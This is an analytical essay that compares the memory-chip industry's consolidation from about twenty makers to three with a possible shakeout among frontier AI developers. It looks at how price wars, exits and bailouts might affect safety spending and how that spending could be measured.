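# Would a memory-chip-style shakeout among frontier AI developers raise or lower safety investment?

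## What a shakeout is and how safety spending is measured

A shakeout is a period in which falling prices force most firms in a market to fail, merge or leave. It usually affects firms that sell a commodity, a product so similar across sellers that buyers choose mainly on price. These firms also have to pay for expensive factories and equipment long before they sell anything. The number of firms making DRAM (dynamic random-access memory, the standard working-memory chip in computers, phones and AI servers) fell from about twenty to three in this way. A shakeout usually leaves an oligopoly, a market with so few sellers that each one's choices visibly affect the others.

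Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest current capability. Like memory-chip makers, they pay for enormous amounts of equipment in advance, and they could go through a similar shakeout if customers came to see their models as interchangeable. The question is how a shakeout would affect safety, meaning the money and computing power developers put into making and testing safe models, and their willingness to hold a model back.

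A shakeout could raise or lower safety investment. A price war drains the cash that pays for safety teams, and a firm that may not last the year has a strong incentive to release early. But the surviving firms may earn more and have fewer rivals to beat to market, so they could afford more testing and longer delays. With little competition, though, they might keep the profit instead.

### The phases of a shakeout

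A shakeout can be split into three phases. During the price war, every firm is still in business, but prices have fallen towards cost or below it, and each firm must find savings or new investors. During the exits, firms go bankrupt, sell themselves to a rival or stop training frontier models, and somebody has to decide what happens to their staff, chips, models and any safety promises they made. In the survivors' market, the remaining firms share the customers, and prices may or may not recover.

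These phases can overlap, because a price war can continue after a merger, but each phase needs separate evidence. If airlines near bankruptcy turned out to skimp on maintenance, that would be evidence about firms in a price war, but not about a profitable firm with two rivals.

### What counts as safety investment

Safety investment is everything a developer gives up for safety, and it takes the form of research, evaluation or restraint.

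Research produces new ways of making models safer. In February 2026, the developer Anthropic set out to build an in-house method that would match the hundreds of outsiders it pays to find jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards). According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic completed the goal in October, after building an automated system and comparing it with the outsiders' attacks on its biological-weapons filters.

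Evaluation means testing a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour, and either the developer or outsiders can do it. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes a pilot in which four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) work inside the company and assess its models, safeguards and monitoring.

Restraint means giving up revenue by delaying, limiting or cancelling a model's training or release for safety reasons. OpenAI paused some frontier training in August 2026, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (2026). By then the company had preliminary evidence that an upcoming model might reach OpenAI's "critical" threshold for cyberattack ability, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*.

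Devoting more computing power, or compute, to safety research can also slow a developer's progress on capabilities, depending on where the compute comes from. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), the economist Li Gan models one developer that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. Taking the extra safety compute from customers leaves every new capability on schedule, while taking it from capability research delays them. Gan's scenario runs for 18 months, from an AI that automates coding to one that outperforms top experts, and halving the share for capability research delays the finish by about four months. A developer short of cash would presumably find either option painful, because customers' compute earns this year's revenue and capability research earns next year's.

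A developer left to itself would spend too little on safety mainly because of an externality, a harm that falls on people outside the transaction, so that the seller does not pay for it. Suppose a $20 million test lowers the chance of an accident by one percentage point, and the accident would do $10 billion of damage. The test is worth $100 million to society, five times its price. But if the developer would bear only a tenth of the damage, through lawsuits and lost customers, the test is worth $10 million to the developer. A developer that considers only its own finances would therefore skip it.

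When a developer publishes a safety method, rivals benefit without paying, which also creates a gap between the profitable and the socially desirable amount of safety spending. Spending need not fall to zero, because liability, reputation and the convictions of staff and founders all raise it. But a richer developer doesn't automatically close the gap.

### Four measures that can disagree

A rise in safety spending can be measured in at least four ways. Spending per developer affects whether any one model gets proper scrutiny. The industry total matters most for the stock of safety knowledge, if developers share what they learn. Safety's share of the research budget is a rough sign of priorities. The public should care most about spending relative to the danger, which is also the hardest to measure.

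Suppose that six developers become three. The survivors have bigger budgets and train more dangerous models, and each spends more on safety than before.

| | Six developers | Three developers |
|---|---|---|
| Research budget, each | $10 billion | $20 billion |
| Safety spending, each | $0.6 billion | $1.0 billion |
| Safety spending, industry total | $3.6 billion | $3.0 billion |
| Safety's share of research budget | 6% | 5% |
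| Danger of each developer's models (index) | 1 | 2 |
| Safety spending per developer, per unit of danger | $0.6 billion | $0.5 billion |

Each survivor spends two-thirds more, and the other three measures all fall. Small changes to the invented numbers also change that pattern. With research budgets of $15 billion instead of $20 billion, safety's share would rise to almost 7%, but the total would still fall. If the number of firms falls from *n* to *m*, each survivor must multiply its spending by *n*/*m* to keep the total level. That means doubling it if six firms become three, and spending nearly seven times as much if twenty become three, as in DRAM.

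When total safety spending falls, the industry doesn't always lose an equal amount of useful work. If all six developers were paying to build much the same test, the industry can lose three copies of it and be little worse off. The loss is greater if they were trying different approaches, because nobody else was working on the ones that end.

Safety's share of spending and the amount spent on it diverge especially fast in AI because budgets grow so quickly. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, a set of databases that the research group was updating in November 2026, puts the growth of compute spending at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. At Anthropic's rate, safety's share of compute could drop by half within a year and safety would still end up with twice as much. Whether the share or the amount matters depends partly on how safety research works. Gan assumes that learning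 depends on safety's share of compute, not the amount, and that returns diminish, so doubling the share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth. If learning depended on the amount instead, fast budget growth alone would speed it up considerably.

There is no agreed unit for danger. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, by the pseudonymous forum writer ptd (2026), assumes that danger doubles with every five points on the ECI, an index of model capability. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 169 on this index, so a model at 205 would be about 150 times as dangerous on that assumption, and hardly any plausible safety budget would grow as much. ptd rightly calls the rule heavily simplified and inaccurate, but it shows how far the fourth measure can diverge from the other three.

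### What developers have disclosed

The best available figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, shortly after the company's chief executive called for a coordinated slowdown of frontier AI. Between 13 and 20 July 2026, about 6% of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety research, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) on the Chinese technology site IT之家. Safety's share was about 12% when Anthropic counted only the research and development that AI itself carries out.

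Anthropic regards the 6% as a conservative estimate because, IT之家 reports, it excludes work that makes models both safer and more capable, as well as the compute that runs safety classifiers, the filters that detect misuse while customers use a model. The company adds that safety research often needs much less compute than training a frontier model, so the share of compute is a poor measure of the share of effort. A developer could have a fifth of its researchers working on safety and still report 6% if they mostly run small experiments.

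One practical reason to measure compute is that, according to Anthropic, it is among the easiest inputs for an outsider to verify (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). Salaries and job titles are easier to relabel.

However, the figure covers only one week, so a big training run that starts or ends in that week would change the percentage without anyone changing their mind about safety. A single figure also can't show a trend, and showing how a shakeout affects safety spending would require the same measure at the same firm before, during and after a fall in prices. The figure is self-reported, although Anthropic plans to bring in outside evaluators to monitor such numbers.

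Anthropic's 6% is also a share of research compute, and much of a developer's compute serves customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving customers in 2025. At a developer with that split, 6% of research compute would be 3% of all compute. Gan's baseline gives safety 5% of all compute, which is about 9% of the compute that Gan's developer spends on research of both kinds. The 9% is the figure to compare with Anthropic's 6%.

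Anthropic published its method and encouraged other developers to release comparable figures, according to International Business Times' *AI Is Doing More Of The Work Behind New AI Models* (2026). None appears to have done so yet. Two figures from OpenAI are not comparable with Anthropic's 6%, which is a share of research. The first is the "about 20%" that Constantin reports, which is the extra compute OpenAI's new safety monitoring uses. The second is a pledge, which doesn't show what the company spent. In 2023, as Gan recounts, OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it had secured by then, spread over four years, to the problem of aligning superintelligent AI (making it pursue the goals people intend). Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew about seventeenfold between 2023 and 2025, so a fifth of the 2023 capacity would be little more than 1% of the 2025 capacity. The true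 fraction is higher if the pledge also covered chips still on order, as it may have. A group of researchers led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

Even if every developer published a figure, comparing the figures would require an agreed boundary between safety work and capability work. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, think this boundary is too fuzzy to classify every project correctly, and would rather count a harmless project as capability work than miss a real capability project. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, take a similar approach and propose disclosures, perhaps every two weeks, that an outside auditor would check. Regular reports would solve the one-week problem. But counting doubtful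 projects as capability work makes any published safety share a lower bound, and the gap between it and the true share could differ from one developer to the next.

Counting publications doesn't require companies to disclose anything. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke (2026) gathered 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index in January 2026, and used a language model to classify each as safety work or not, based on its title. Safety's share was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at DeepMind and falling steadily at Anthropic. The decline surprised Finke, given Anthropic's reputation. The margins of error overlapped or nearly did.

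Readers of the forum copy of *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* soon pointed out that the count had missed a separate Anthropic blog that carries much of the company's safety work, and that DeepMind publishes a lot of general science, which lowers its safety share. The most serious objection was that developers rarely publish the research that makes their frontier models more capable, so the total leaves out much of the work that safety competes with. For work on frontier models, that would make the published safety share higher than the true one. A developer could also raise its score by publishing less of its capability research. Publication counts measure what a developer has shared, which matters for the industry's common stock of safety knowledge, but not how much it spent on safety.

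Outside graders look at practices instead. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) rated OpenAI best at risk assessment for its broader set of evaluations and its work with external testers, and gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Such grades can reflect things that a compute share misses, such as whether outsiders got to test a model, but they don't measure what the testing cost.

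## How memory-chip makers fell from about twenty to three

DRAM makers have gone through every phase of a shakeout, including several price wars. *Memory Mania* (Patel, Wang and Xie, 2026) counts about twenty meaningful suppliers in the mid-1990s and three or four today. The count depends on what qualifies as "meaningful", because a few small firms, such as Taiwan's Nanya, still make older types of chip. Sales were already concentrated by 2003, when four makers had over 80% of the market, and by 2013 three had over 90%.

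### Why every maker builds at once

A new fab (a chip factory) with leading-edge equipment cost about $1.7 billion in 2001 and as much as $10 billion by the mid-2010s, according to McKinsey's *Memory*. Building one takes years, and engineers then need more time to get most of the chips on each wafer (the silicon disc they are cut from) working. The fab and its equipment account for most of a chip's cost, so a maker lowers its cost per chip by running the fab as close to full capacity as it can. It also has to keep moving to smaller circuits, which fit more memory on a wafer. One of Samsung's newest processes gets about 70% more memory from each wafer than the process two generations earlier.

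DRAM makers can do little to escape this race through better design. DRAM is a commodity because it follows common technical standards, which let a computer maker swap one supplier's chips for another's.

In the early 1990s, personal computers running Windows needed about four times as much memory as earlier ones, and the existing fabs couldn't keep up. Prices rose, and the leading suppliers' gross margins went well above 50%. New fabs looked like excellent investments at those prices, so chipmakers announced about 50 fab projects in 1995 and 1996. But the new fabs all sold into the same market. By 1996 the shortage had become a glut, prices had fallen by more than 60%, and many firms were leaving the market, as Patel and colleagues recount.

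Even a maker that saw the glut coming had little reason to hold back, because its rivals would build anyway. It would miss the good years and still suffer the low prices.

### Why makers keep producing at a loss

Suppose a chip costs $3 to make. Of that, $1 is running cost (materials, power and wages) and $2 is the chip's share of a fab the maker has already paid for. The fab can make 100 million chips a year, and a glut has pushed the price down to $1.50 a chip.

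If the maker keeps producing, it takes in $150 million and spends $100 million on running costs. The remaining $50 million covers a quarter of the year's $200 million fab cost, so the maker loses $150 million. If it stops, it takes in nothing and loses the whole $200 million. It therefore loses less by producing, even though each chip sells for half of what it cost to make. Every other maker faces the same choice, so they all keep producing and the price stays low. At any price between $1 and $3 per chip, the whole industry loses money, but no maker gains by stopping.

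But the $50 million isn't enough to buy the next generation of equipment. A maker that can't borrow the difference ends up with higher costs than its rivals, sells less and has even less cash for the generation after that. Patel and colleagues say most DRAM makers failed this way.

Prices can also fall below running cost, as they did in 2008. The price of a standard chip dropped from $2.29 to $0.58, while the running cost was about $1, according to TrendForce's *Major events in the 2008 DRAM industry* (2008). The final price didn't even cover testing and packaging, which cost $0.60 to $0.70 per chip. Makers then took nearly 20% of the world's capacity out of use, but by that time the industry had lost more than $8 billion in three quarters.

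*The Semiconductor Industry and South Korea's Hynix Corporation* (Manyin, Cooney and Grimmett, 2003), a report for the US Congress, explains why DRAM makers can't close for a year and sell from inventory, as firms in many industries could. Chips and equipment go out of date quickly, and a firm that misses the next upturn may never catch up. In the slump of 2001, virtually every maker was producing at a substantial loss, and each hoped that another would give up first.

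Economists call this a war of attrition. One firm's exit raises prices for those that stay, so each firm would rather wait for another to leave. The winner is the firm that can lose money for longest, which may not be the one with the lowest costs or the best chips. Even Micron, the American maker that became one of the three survivors, was unprofitable in six of the ten years before 2012, according to Bloomberg's *Micron Biggest Winner as Elpida Bankruptcy Sidelines Rival* (2012). A company in that position scrutinizes any spending that neither lowers its costs nor brings in cash soon. The length of a price war may therefore affect safety investment as much as how far prices fall.

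### From American to Japanese to Korean makers

American firms dominated the early market and lost it within a decade. Their share of DRAM sales fell from 70% in 1978 to 20% in 1986, while the Japanese share rose from under 30% to about 75% (Irwin 1996, *The U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Trade Conflict*). The slump of 1985, when the memory-chip market shrank by 60%, completed the decline. Intel left that year, and only Texas Instruments and Micron stayed among the American firms that made DRAM to sell to others. Mostek went bankrupt, but most of the others moved to other kinds of chip, and Intel did very well selling processors.

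Japanese memory makers outlasted their American competitors despite larger reported losses. According to Tech Monitor, American producers lost about $2 billion in 1985 and 1986, while Japanese producers reportedly lost $4 billion. Irwin thinks Japanese firms lasted longer partly because many had close ties to a large bank, which gave them easier access to capital in a downturn. Three-quarters of the fall in American firms' revenue came from weak demand and the rest from lost market share, so he rejects the popular view that Japan chose 1985 to drive the Americans out.

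The US government stepped in anyway. Under a 1986 agreement, Japan promised to stop its makers from selling chips below cost, and the US Department of Commerce set a minimum price for each Japanese firm every quarter. A secret side letter recorded that the American industry expected foreign firms to get slightly more than 20% of the Japanese market within five years. To raise export prices, Japan's trade ministry pressed Japanese makers to produce less.

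The 1986 agreement between the US and Japanese governments briefly kept memory prices up, which the industry couldn't do by itself. *The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement* (Baldwin, 1994) found that the minimum prices kept profits in the memory business unusually high, and Japanese firms made up about 90% of that business. They reportedly made $1.2 billion in 1988 on a single generation of chip. Computer manufacturers paid the higher prices, and the American firms that had left DRAM did not come back. The high prices and profits also sped up the entry of South Korean makers, whom the agreement did not cover.

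Those competitors took most of Japan's business. Japanese makers had more than 70% of the market until about 1990 and only around 10% by 2008, according to *Moore's Law, Increasing Complexity, and the Limits of Organization* (Chuma and Hashimoto, 2008). Fujitsu left in 1998, Toshiba in 2001 and Mitsubishi in 2002, while NEC and Hitachi combined their DRAM businesses in 1999 to form Elpida. These firms were still presenting some of the world's most advanced designs at engineering conferences, but they lost to rivals that were faster or cheaper. Samsung got new generations into production first, and by 1997 Micron had shrunk one standard chip to a fifth of the size of NEC's 1991 version.

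Samsung made its biggest gains when the market was at its worst. In 2001, after the price of a chip fell from $12 or $13 to about $1, Samsung's share of the DRAM market rose from 23% to about a third. The market had shrunk by 60%, so Samsung's DRAM revenue must still have fallen by roughly two-fifths. In 2008, Samsung set out to double its memory output while others were closing production lines. TrendForce believed that Samsung wanted some of its rivals driven out.

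### Hynix and the trade disputes

Hynix nearly became one of those rivals. It came from a 1999 merger in which Hyundai's chip company absorbed LG's, while the South Korean government was pressing conglomerates to concentrate on fewer businesses. The merger added 6 trillion won of LG's debt to Hyundai's own. Then prices collapsed, and Hynix needed four rescues in two years, which Manyin and colleagues describe in detail.

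In January 2001, the state-owned Korea Development Bank rolled over 1.3 trillion won ($1.1 billion) of maturing Hynix bonds for a year and resold them to investors with government guarantees. Officials said the programme was open to any qualified and viable firm. In May, 17 Korean banks agreed to buy another 1 trillion won of bonds. The relief did not last, and in October more than 100 creditors agreed on a package worth over 5 trillion won ($4.2 billion). They swapped 3 trillion won of debt for shares and postponed repayment of much of the rest, and five of them lent Hynix another 650 billion won. In return, Hynix promised to raise 2.6 trillion won by the end of 2002 by selling assets and retiring debt.

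In December 2002, the creditors gave Hynix relief on another 4.9 trillion won ($4.1 billion) of debt. They turned 1.9 trillion won into shares, postponed repayment of the other 3 trillion until 2006, and cut the interest rate on it by more than half. This time the existing shareholders took a heavy loss, since every 21 of their shares became one. Hynix also had to sell more assets, and the creditors, who now owned most of the company, intended to find a buyer for it.

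In April 2002, Micron agreed to take over Hynix's DRAM business. Hynix's largest creditors and the Korean government supported the deal, but Hynix's board vetoed it because chip prices had risen and the board thought the offer was too low. Six months later, Micron filed a trade complaint, arguing that Korean subsidies were allowing Hynix and Samsung to cut prices and take its customers.

The dispute was over whether the Korean government or the creditors had decided to lend to Hynix. Over 90% of the new loans in October 2001 came from banks whose largest shareholder was the government, which had nationalised many weak banks after the 1997 crisis. The government replied that the creditors had decided for themselves. Citibank and Germany's Commerzbank had supported the rescues, and at least one state-owned bank had preferred to write off its loans at a 75% loss. Manyin and colleagues think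 that even privately owned banks would have had strong reasons to keep Hynix in business, because its collapse would have hurt them too. Hynix also accounted for about 4% of South Korea's exports.

American officials sided with Micron. They proposed a 57% duty on Hynix's chips in the spring of 2003, found almost no subsidy to Samsung, and issued a final order that August, according to the US Department of Commerce (2005). The Council of the European Union set its own duty at 34.8% for Hynix and zero for Samsung. In 2005, a World Trade Organization panel found faults in the European case, including its treatment of the May 2001 rescue as a government contribution, according to a later European Union regulation. The Council lifted the duty in April 2008, and SK hynix (2008) welcomed the decision as a vindication.

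The creditors who kept Hynix going in 2001 could not have known how well it would do. It survived the dispute, and the SK group bought control of it in 2012 and renamed it SK hynix. It is now the second-largest DRAM maker in the world.

### The rescues of 2008 and 2009

The next crash led to rescues in four places at once. IEEE Spectrum and TrendForce both listed the offers as they stood that winter, but some of their figures differ. For Taiwan, TrendForce reported a fund half as large as the one in the table.

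| Maker | Sum | Terms | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hynix | 500 billion won ($386 million) from a creditor bank and four other large shareholders | Shareholders also to join a 300 billion won share issue; debt rolled over to the end of 2009 | Survived |
| Qimonda (Germany) | €325 million: €150 million from the state of Saxony, €75 million from its parent Infineon, €100 million from a Portuguese bank | A loan from Saxony, matched by money from the other two | Insolvent in January 2009 |
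| Elpida (Japan) | 160 billion yen ($1.7 billion), of which 40 billion from a state bank | Recovery plan and quarterly reports to the trade ministry | Bankrupt in February 2012 |
| Taiwan's makers | Up to NT$200 billion ($6 billion) | Merge, and work more closely with Micron and Elpida | Merger plan failed |

Qimonda filed for insolvency about a month after the lenders announced their package, before the money was in place. It had been a leader in the move to larger wafers, and its chips saved power, but McKinsey notes that it was never very profitable and depended heavily on memory for PCs and servers.

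Elpida's rescue was more complicated. The government-owned Development Bank of Japan bought 30 billion yen of its preferred shares and lent it another 10 billion, private banks were to lend 100 billion, and a Taiwanese state-backed company was to invest 20 billion, according to IndustryWeek. If the Development Bank lost money on its investment, taxpayers would cover 50% to 80% of the loss, The Japan Times (2009) reported. The bank could convert its preferred shares into ordinary ones after three years, according to elEconomista.

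Elpida went bankrupt less than three years later. It never received the Taiwanese money, because chip prices recovered and it no longer wanted it. But makers raised DRAM production by 50% in 2011, the average price halved, and every maker except Samsung lost money, according to Evertiq's *DRAM troubles come to an end, key to success is cloud storage*. Elpida also blamed the strong yen and floods in Thailand, which had disrupted hard-drive production and so reduced demand for memory (Associated Press, *Japanese chipmaker Elpida files for bankruptcy*, 2012). It asked for a second bailout but didn't get one.

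Elpida's debts were 448 billion yen ($5.4 billion), making it the largest failure of a Japanese manufacturer up to then, according to *Japan's Elpida to be delisted from Tokyo Stock Exchange* (2012). If the Development Bank lost its entire 30 billion yen shareholding, taxpayers would bear up to 24 billion yen of the loss. Micron bought the company for 60 billion yen in cash and another 140 billion yen, according to ABI's *Elpida Seeks U.S. Court Approval for Sale to Micron*. The sale, completed in 2013, left Samsung, SK hynix and Micron as the three remaining memory-chip makers.

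Taiwan's government wanted one strong company but did not get it. Taiwanese makers were still separate in 2012, when TrendForce was urging them to integrate their production faster. Two of them, Nanya and Winbond, survive as small suppliers of older chips.

### Whether aid prevented exits or prolonged the glut

Aid kept Hynix in business and probably gave Elpida two or three more years, but it didn't help Qimonda. Elpida's president, Yukio Sakamoto, later argued that 30 billion yen of state money had been too little. He thought the banks couldn't have let the company fail if the loan had been much larger, and that a commercial bank might have taken responsibility for it if there had been no state money at all. The Shashi's *Taking ¥30bn of state preferred shares under the Industrial Revitalisation Act (2009)*, a partly machine-compiled company history that quotes him, doubts that more money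 would have changed the result. By 2009 governments or banks were backing almost every maker except Samsung, so more aid mostly kept a company in the same war of attrition for longer.

Critics at the time said rescues prolonged the glut by keeping unwanted capacity running. Hynix, one of the rescued companies, had about a fifth of the market in 2001, so the effect could have been large. Micron, which was losing about $1 billion a year, believed it was.

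But the critics assume that a failed maker's fabs would close, and often they would have stayed open. Micron wanted to buy Hynix's business in 2002, and it kept Elpida's plants going after 2013. In the invented example above, a fab costs $1 a chip to run and can sell its chips for $1.50, so a buyer who gets it cheaply out of bankruptcy has good reason to keep it running. Bankruptcy removes the debt and the shareholders, but the fab can keep making chips.

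Aid probably did more harm through new investment. Elpida was to spend its money on better equipment that would produce more memory, and McKinsey suspects that subsidies and credits encouraged some makers to expand. Each rescue also left one more company deciding for itself when to build. Two years after the rescues, those companies raised output by half in a single year. The aid therefore seems to have prolonged the glut, although nobody can know what would have happened if Hynix had closed in 2001 or Elpida in 2009.

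The rescuers used their considerable power over these firms to get repayment plans, asset sales, mergers and progress reports. None of the terms described above concerned the quality or security of the chips. A government or creditor could ask for safety commitments when rescuing an AI developer, but the memory rescues provide no evidence that it would think of doing so.

There is also little sign that the price wars favored the companies with the best engineers. Japanese firms and Qimonda had excellent technology and failed, while Hynix came close to bankruptcy and survived because its creditors couldn't afford to let it fail. If a shakeout among AI developers worked the same way, survival would depend more on having funders willing to wait out losses than on care or skill.

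### Price-fixing before there were three

DRAM makers also tried to escape the price war by illegally fixing prices. In early 2002, chip prices rose from about $1 to between $3 and $4 although demand for PCs was still weak. Computer makers were angry, and by June the US Department of Justice was investigating all the leading suppliers. Infineon pleaded guilty in 2004 and was fined $160 million. Hynix and Samsung pleaded guilty in 2005 and were fined $185 million and $300 million, and Elpida pleaded guilty in 2006 and was fined $84 million. Micron cooperated with the investigators and avoided prosecution. In 2010 the European Commission fined a group of makers a further €331 million.

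The conspiracy in these cases ran from about 1999 to 2002, when there were four large makers and several smaller ones, so the cases don't show what happens when only three firms remain. It also wasn't very effective, since prices fell by more than 90% in the middle of it. The makers colluded in response to the price war, but the pressure to expand was stronger than their agreement. An industry with few enough sellers to attract a competition authority can therefore still have too many to prevent a price crash.

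### What three survivors did

After Elpida was gone, the remaining makers changed their behaviour. Executives began telling investors that they would not add capacity merely to gain market share. McKinsey calculates that memory makers earned no more than their cost of capital over the years 1996 to 2012. From the second quarter of 2013, their average operating profit was above 15% of sales, and it reached 25% in 2015.

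McKinsey attributes most of the higher profit to consolidation, but some of it would probably have come without the exits. Smartphones and data centres had made demand steadier, and smaller circuits had become harder to make, so supply grew more slowly. Those changes also helped the makers of flash memory (which keeps data when the power is off), and flash had never had many makers.

For several years, the three survivors had money and few rivals, which makes them a useful test of what such firms spend on safety. During that period, researchers discovered Rowhammer, a flaw that lets a program corrupt memory it doesn't have permission to change.

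Server demand produced a boom in 2017 and 2018, the makers expanded, and prices fell again in 2019. The pandemic brought another shortage, as customers ordered two or three times what they needed, and then another glut. In 2023 SK hynix had an operating loss of 7.7 trillion won (about $6 billion), and Samsung's chip division had an operating loss of 14.9 trillion won (about $11 billion). Micron lost $5.8 billion in its 2023 financial year. These figures include flash memory and, at Samsung, other chips too, but DRAM was a large part of the business at all three. None of them failed, and they had entered the slump with much stronger finances than Qimonda or Elpida ever had.

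### The shortage of 2026 and a fourth maker

Three years later, the same companies are earning more than ever. The table gives TrendForce's estimates for the third quarter of three different years, as reported in Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics Increases DRAM Market Share to 44% in Q3* and Evertiq's *Global DRAM revenue jumps 30.9% in 3Q25* (2025) and *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026).

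| | 2021 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry revenue in the quarter | $26.6 billion | $41.4 billion | $192.6 billion |
| Samsung's share | 44.0% | 32.6% | 37.8% |
| SK hynix's share | 27.2% | 33.2% | 28.7% |
| Micron's share | 22.9% | 25.7% | 20.6% |
| The three together | 94.1% | 91.5% | 87.1% |

Almost all of the growth since 2025 comes from higher prices. Shipments, measured in bits, grew by only about 4%, according to the research firm Counterpoint, cited in 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026). AI data centres are the main cause. *Wall Street thinks memory is AI's golden ticket* (Roytburg, 2026) explains that a single AI server needs eight to ten times as much DRAM as a traditional server. The makers also moved wafers from ordinary memory to the more profitable high-bandwidth memory that sits next to AI processors. This left too little ordinary memory, and its price then rose even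 faster. Counterpoint's analyst says that AI has turned memory from a commodity into a scarce resource, and that customers now worry more about getting chips than about their price. But the chips are still as interchangeable as before, which suggests that a shortage can temporarily hide the fact that a product is a commodity.

The three leaders have lost market share during the boom, despite their profits. Small Taiwanese makers are filling orders for older chips that the leaders no longer want to make. CXMT, a Chinese company, is a larger challenge. Its share of the market rose from 4% to 10% in the year to mid-2026, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share*, then slipped to 9% in the third quarter. CXMT can afford to build more capacity. It expected a profit of nearly $20 billion for the first nine months of 2026, after a loss a year earlier (Li, 2026, *CXMT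 eyes nearly US$20 billion profit*). It also raised up to 66.6 billion yuan (about $10 billion) by selling shares in July (곽, 2026, *中 CXMT, 3분기 매출 600%대 급증 전망…최대 4000억 자사주 매입*).

In early 2009, Nam Hyung Kim, an analyst at the research firm iSuppli, told IEEE Spectrum that he had never believed DRAM would shrink to two or three companies, because new makers replaced the old ones whenever profits returned. He predicted a Chinese entrant within five years, but high entry costs kept newcomers out for longer. The three-firm market made him seem wrong for a while, but newcomers did eventually enter.

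Experts disagree about whether another crash will follow. Earlier booms peaked within one or two years, but Patel and colleagues expect this one to be larger and longer. The main new fabs should open in late 2027 or 2028. Willy Shih, a Harvard professor who has followed the industry since the 1980s, told Roytburg to expect the "same cycle, except bigger amplitude". TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* gives a more hopeful outlook because large customers are now signing long-term supply contracts that could steady prices.

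Today's contracts mostly seem to help the customers. Price ceilings cover nearly half of the memory that makers sell, according to Evertiq, and are already slowing the rise in prices. But a ceiling doesn't help a maker in a glut, when it would need a minimum price or customers who must buy the chips even if they no longer want them.

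## How far the AI market of 2026 resembles memory chips

AI developers and cloud companies are making much the same bet that chipmakers made in 1995. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's spending on AI chips and data centres at close to $1 trillion a year, which takes most of the operating profit of the cloud companies leading the build-out. Besides overbuilding, a DRAM-style shakeout would require customers to treat models as interchangeable and developers to keep selling at prices that don't cover what they have spent.

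### The price war of September 2026

On 21 September 2026, xAI, part of Elon Musk's SpaceX, released Grok 4.7 and promoted it on performance for the price. The next day, OpenAI and Anthropic released cheaper models within hours of each other. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna cost top business customers half as much as the previous versions. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 cost about 40% less to run than the two-month-old Opus 5. *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier* (Mills, 2026) reported that xAI lost much of its price advantage in a day.

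Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, add to the pressure on prices. According to *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* (Matsuoka, 2026), GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, matches the best closed models on long coding tasks at about a sixth of the price. In *Patience on AI* (2026), the analyst Patience argues that open models can set the price without winning market share. Customers who could switch to a free model can use that option to bargain for a lower price, even if they never switch.

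Ara Kharazian, an economist at the business-spending company Ramp, says in *What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026) that the price war is reducing what OpenAI and Anthropic can earn from their models. The two developers attribute the price cuts to greater efficiency. Both can be true. DRAM also gets cheaper in good years, as circuits shrink, and its makers get into trouble only when prices fall faster than costs. Margins are therefore better evidence of a shakeout than prices.

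Anthropic's figures come from the prospectus for its November share listing, as summarised in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI is still private, so its figures come from leaks reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) and *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). Anthropic's adjusted margin leaves out share-based pay and charges for a donation programme, and OpenAI may adjust its own differently.

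| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, second quarter of 2026 | $6.7 billion | $11.6 billion |
| Revenue, third quarter | $10 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin, second quarter | −150% | 19% |
| Adjusted operating margin, third quarter | −109% | 15% |
| Operating loss before adjustments, third quarter | $13.5 billion | $0.6 billion |

The revenue gap is somewhat smaller than it looks, because Anthropic counts the full value of sales through its cloud partners as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its share of some such sales.

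These margins don't look like those of memory makers in a glut. OpenAI's margin improved in a quarter with aggressive price cuts. Anthropic's fell largely because it had to buy expensive computing power on short-term contracts. Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters, but revenue still rose by $5.4 billion. The cuts and discounts therefore offset only about a tenth of the growth from heavier use. OpenAI's enormous loss includes the cost of developing future models, so it doesn't show that OpenAI loses money on each request.

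However, the September cuts came nine days before the quarter ended, so these figures barely reflect them. Early signs since then are worse for OpenAI. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and about 20% below its internal target.

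### Whether customers can swap one model for another

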